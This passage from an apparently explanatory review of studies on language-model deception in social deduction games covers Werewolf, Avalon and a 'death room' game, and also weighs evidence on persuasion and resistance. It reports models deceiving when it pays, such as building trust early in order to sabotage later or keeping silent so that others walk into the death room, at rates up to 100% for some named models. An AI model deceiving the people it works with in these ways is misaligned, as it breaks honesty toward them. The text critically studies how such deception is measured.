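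Villagers' chance of winning = 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 24/105, or about 23%

If exiles were random, the Villagers would win 23% of games and the Werewolves would win the other 77% without lying. The Werewolves' 70 wins are therefore no evidence that the model lies well. The Villagers did win less than 23% of the time, but this may be partly because some votes failed to reach a majority. If nobody is exiled on the first day and later exiles are random, the Villagers' chance of winning falls to about 8%.

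The detection scores are also hard to interpret. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged it. Their reported accuracy was 52%, but the study's own counts give 57%. By those counts, they flagged 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of honest ones, for a d′ of only about 0.3. But the ordinary Villagers had labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, close to the Werewolves' 76%. The label evidently covers caution and holding back as well as lying, so the low score may reflect the labels more than the players' judgement.

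The players learned something from the debates. Their suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game, while their suspicion of Villagers stayed around 45%. Agarwal and colleagues hypothesize that deception improves faster than detection as models develop. Testing this would require comparing several models of different ability, but they used only one, which they don't name.

### Deceiving and detecting in recent models

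In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) varied how long GPT-5.1 reasoned before acting in Avalon, the game Saad and colleagues used to train their lie detectors. In the five-player version, two evil players know each other's roles and try to sabotage missions. One of the three good players, Merlin, also knows who is evil but must hide that knowledge, because the evil players can still win at the end by identifying Merlin.

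More thinking went with more patient deception. Evil players let an early mission succeed, which earns them trust for later, in 9 of 12 games with medium or high effort, compared with none of the 6 matched low-effort games and 36% of 76 other low-effort games. The evil side's success at identifying Merlin also rose with effort, from 67% to 75% and then 100%. Identifying Merlin is a form of detection, so thinking may have improved both deception and detection, but these percentages come from three or four attempts each. Ellawela didn't score how well the good players spotted lies.

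Current models can detect lies far better than chance when they only read a game. In the test by Saad and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as their trained detector, which named both secret players in 72% of games. Picking two players at random would have been right in 16.7%. Claude's score came from a second attempt. On the first, it refused to continue in 16 of the 25 games, apparently because the prompt's requests for reasoning looked like an attempt to extract its private thinking, so the researchers reworded them. Refusals can therefore lower a model's detection score, just as they can lower its persuasion score.

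Casey and colleagues tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a game that assigns no player the role of liar. Four players choose between four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth two points to a player alone in the room and less to players who share it. The fourth is the "death room", where a player loses a point. One player knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone does. The researchers told every player to maximise its score and told the informed player that its knowledge was secret, but never told it to deceive.

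The informed player behaved deceptively in 73% of games, either by misleading the others or by keeping quiet. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest than the less capable ones. But these rates measure willingness to deceive rather than skill, because the game requires hardly any. Uninformed players will naturally take one room each, which sends somebody to the death room, so the informed player only has to say nothing. At least one player entered the death room in 94% of all games.

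The other players' main weakness was that they didn't believe the truth. When the informed player openly named the death room, somebody still entered it in 81% of games. Among players who received an honest warning, 44% of those who voiced doubts entered the death room, compared with 21% of those who didn't.

Casey and colleagues then told all the players that one of them knew the death room, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. When the informed player was honest, the share of games in which someone entered the death room dropped from 88% to 0.4%. The players could already follow good advice but had lacked a reason to trust it. If one sentence can change the results this much, a gap between deceiving and detecting in such a game partly reflects what its designers told the players.

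These results show that recent models often deceive when it benefits them, and that at least some can identify liars from a transcript. They don't show whether models are better at deceiving or at detecting deception. Finding out would require scoring the same models on both skills, with rules under which a player who neither lies nor detects lies would win about half the time.

### Why a correlation says little about transfer

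Even a perfect correlation between persuasion and resistance would not show which skill transfers better to new topics. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of cases as persuaders and in 30%, 50% and 70% as resisters, so the two skills are perfectly correlated. A developer then trains one copy of the medium model to persuade and another to resist, and both gain 30 points on familiar topics. On new topics, the persuader might gain 24 points and the resister 6, for transfer ratios of 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios could equally be reversed, because the original scores don't constrain them.

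A correlation across models also reflects several causes. Larger models have usually learned more facts, which helps them defend true answers whether or not they are good at judging arguments. Safety training can lower a model's persuasion score while raising its resistance score, because it can make the model refuse to argue for falsehoods and hold on to the truth more firmly. *Reasoning or Rambling?* excluded o4-mini from its tests on opinions because the model refused so many questions.

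Roy's nine models also aren't independent of each other. Four are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, and another is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. Among the Qwen models, which have more of their training in common, persuasion and resistance didn't rise together. Larger models were little better at persuading than small ones, while resistance was lowest at 7 billion parameters and highest at 14 billion.

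Switching a model's thinking on and off avoids most of these problems and is the best evidence here that reasoning improves resistance, but it does not specifically train the model in either skill. Ju and colleagues did train models to persuade, though they could have learned more by also testing the trained models as targets. If practice at persuading had made those models harder to persuade, even with tactics they had never practised, developers would have a way to train resistance without first working out which arguments are sound.
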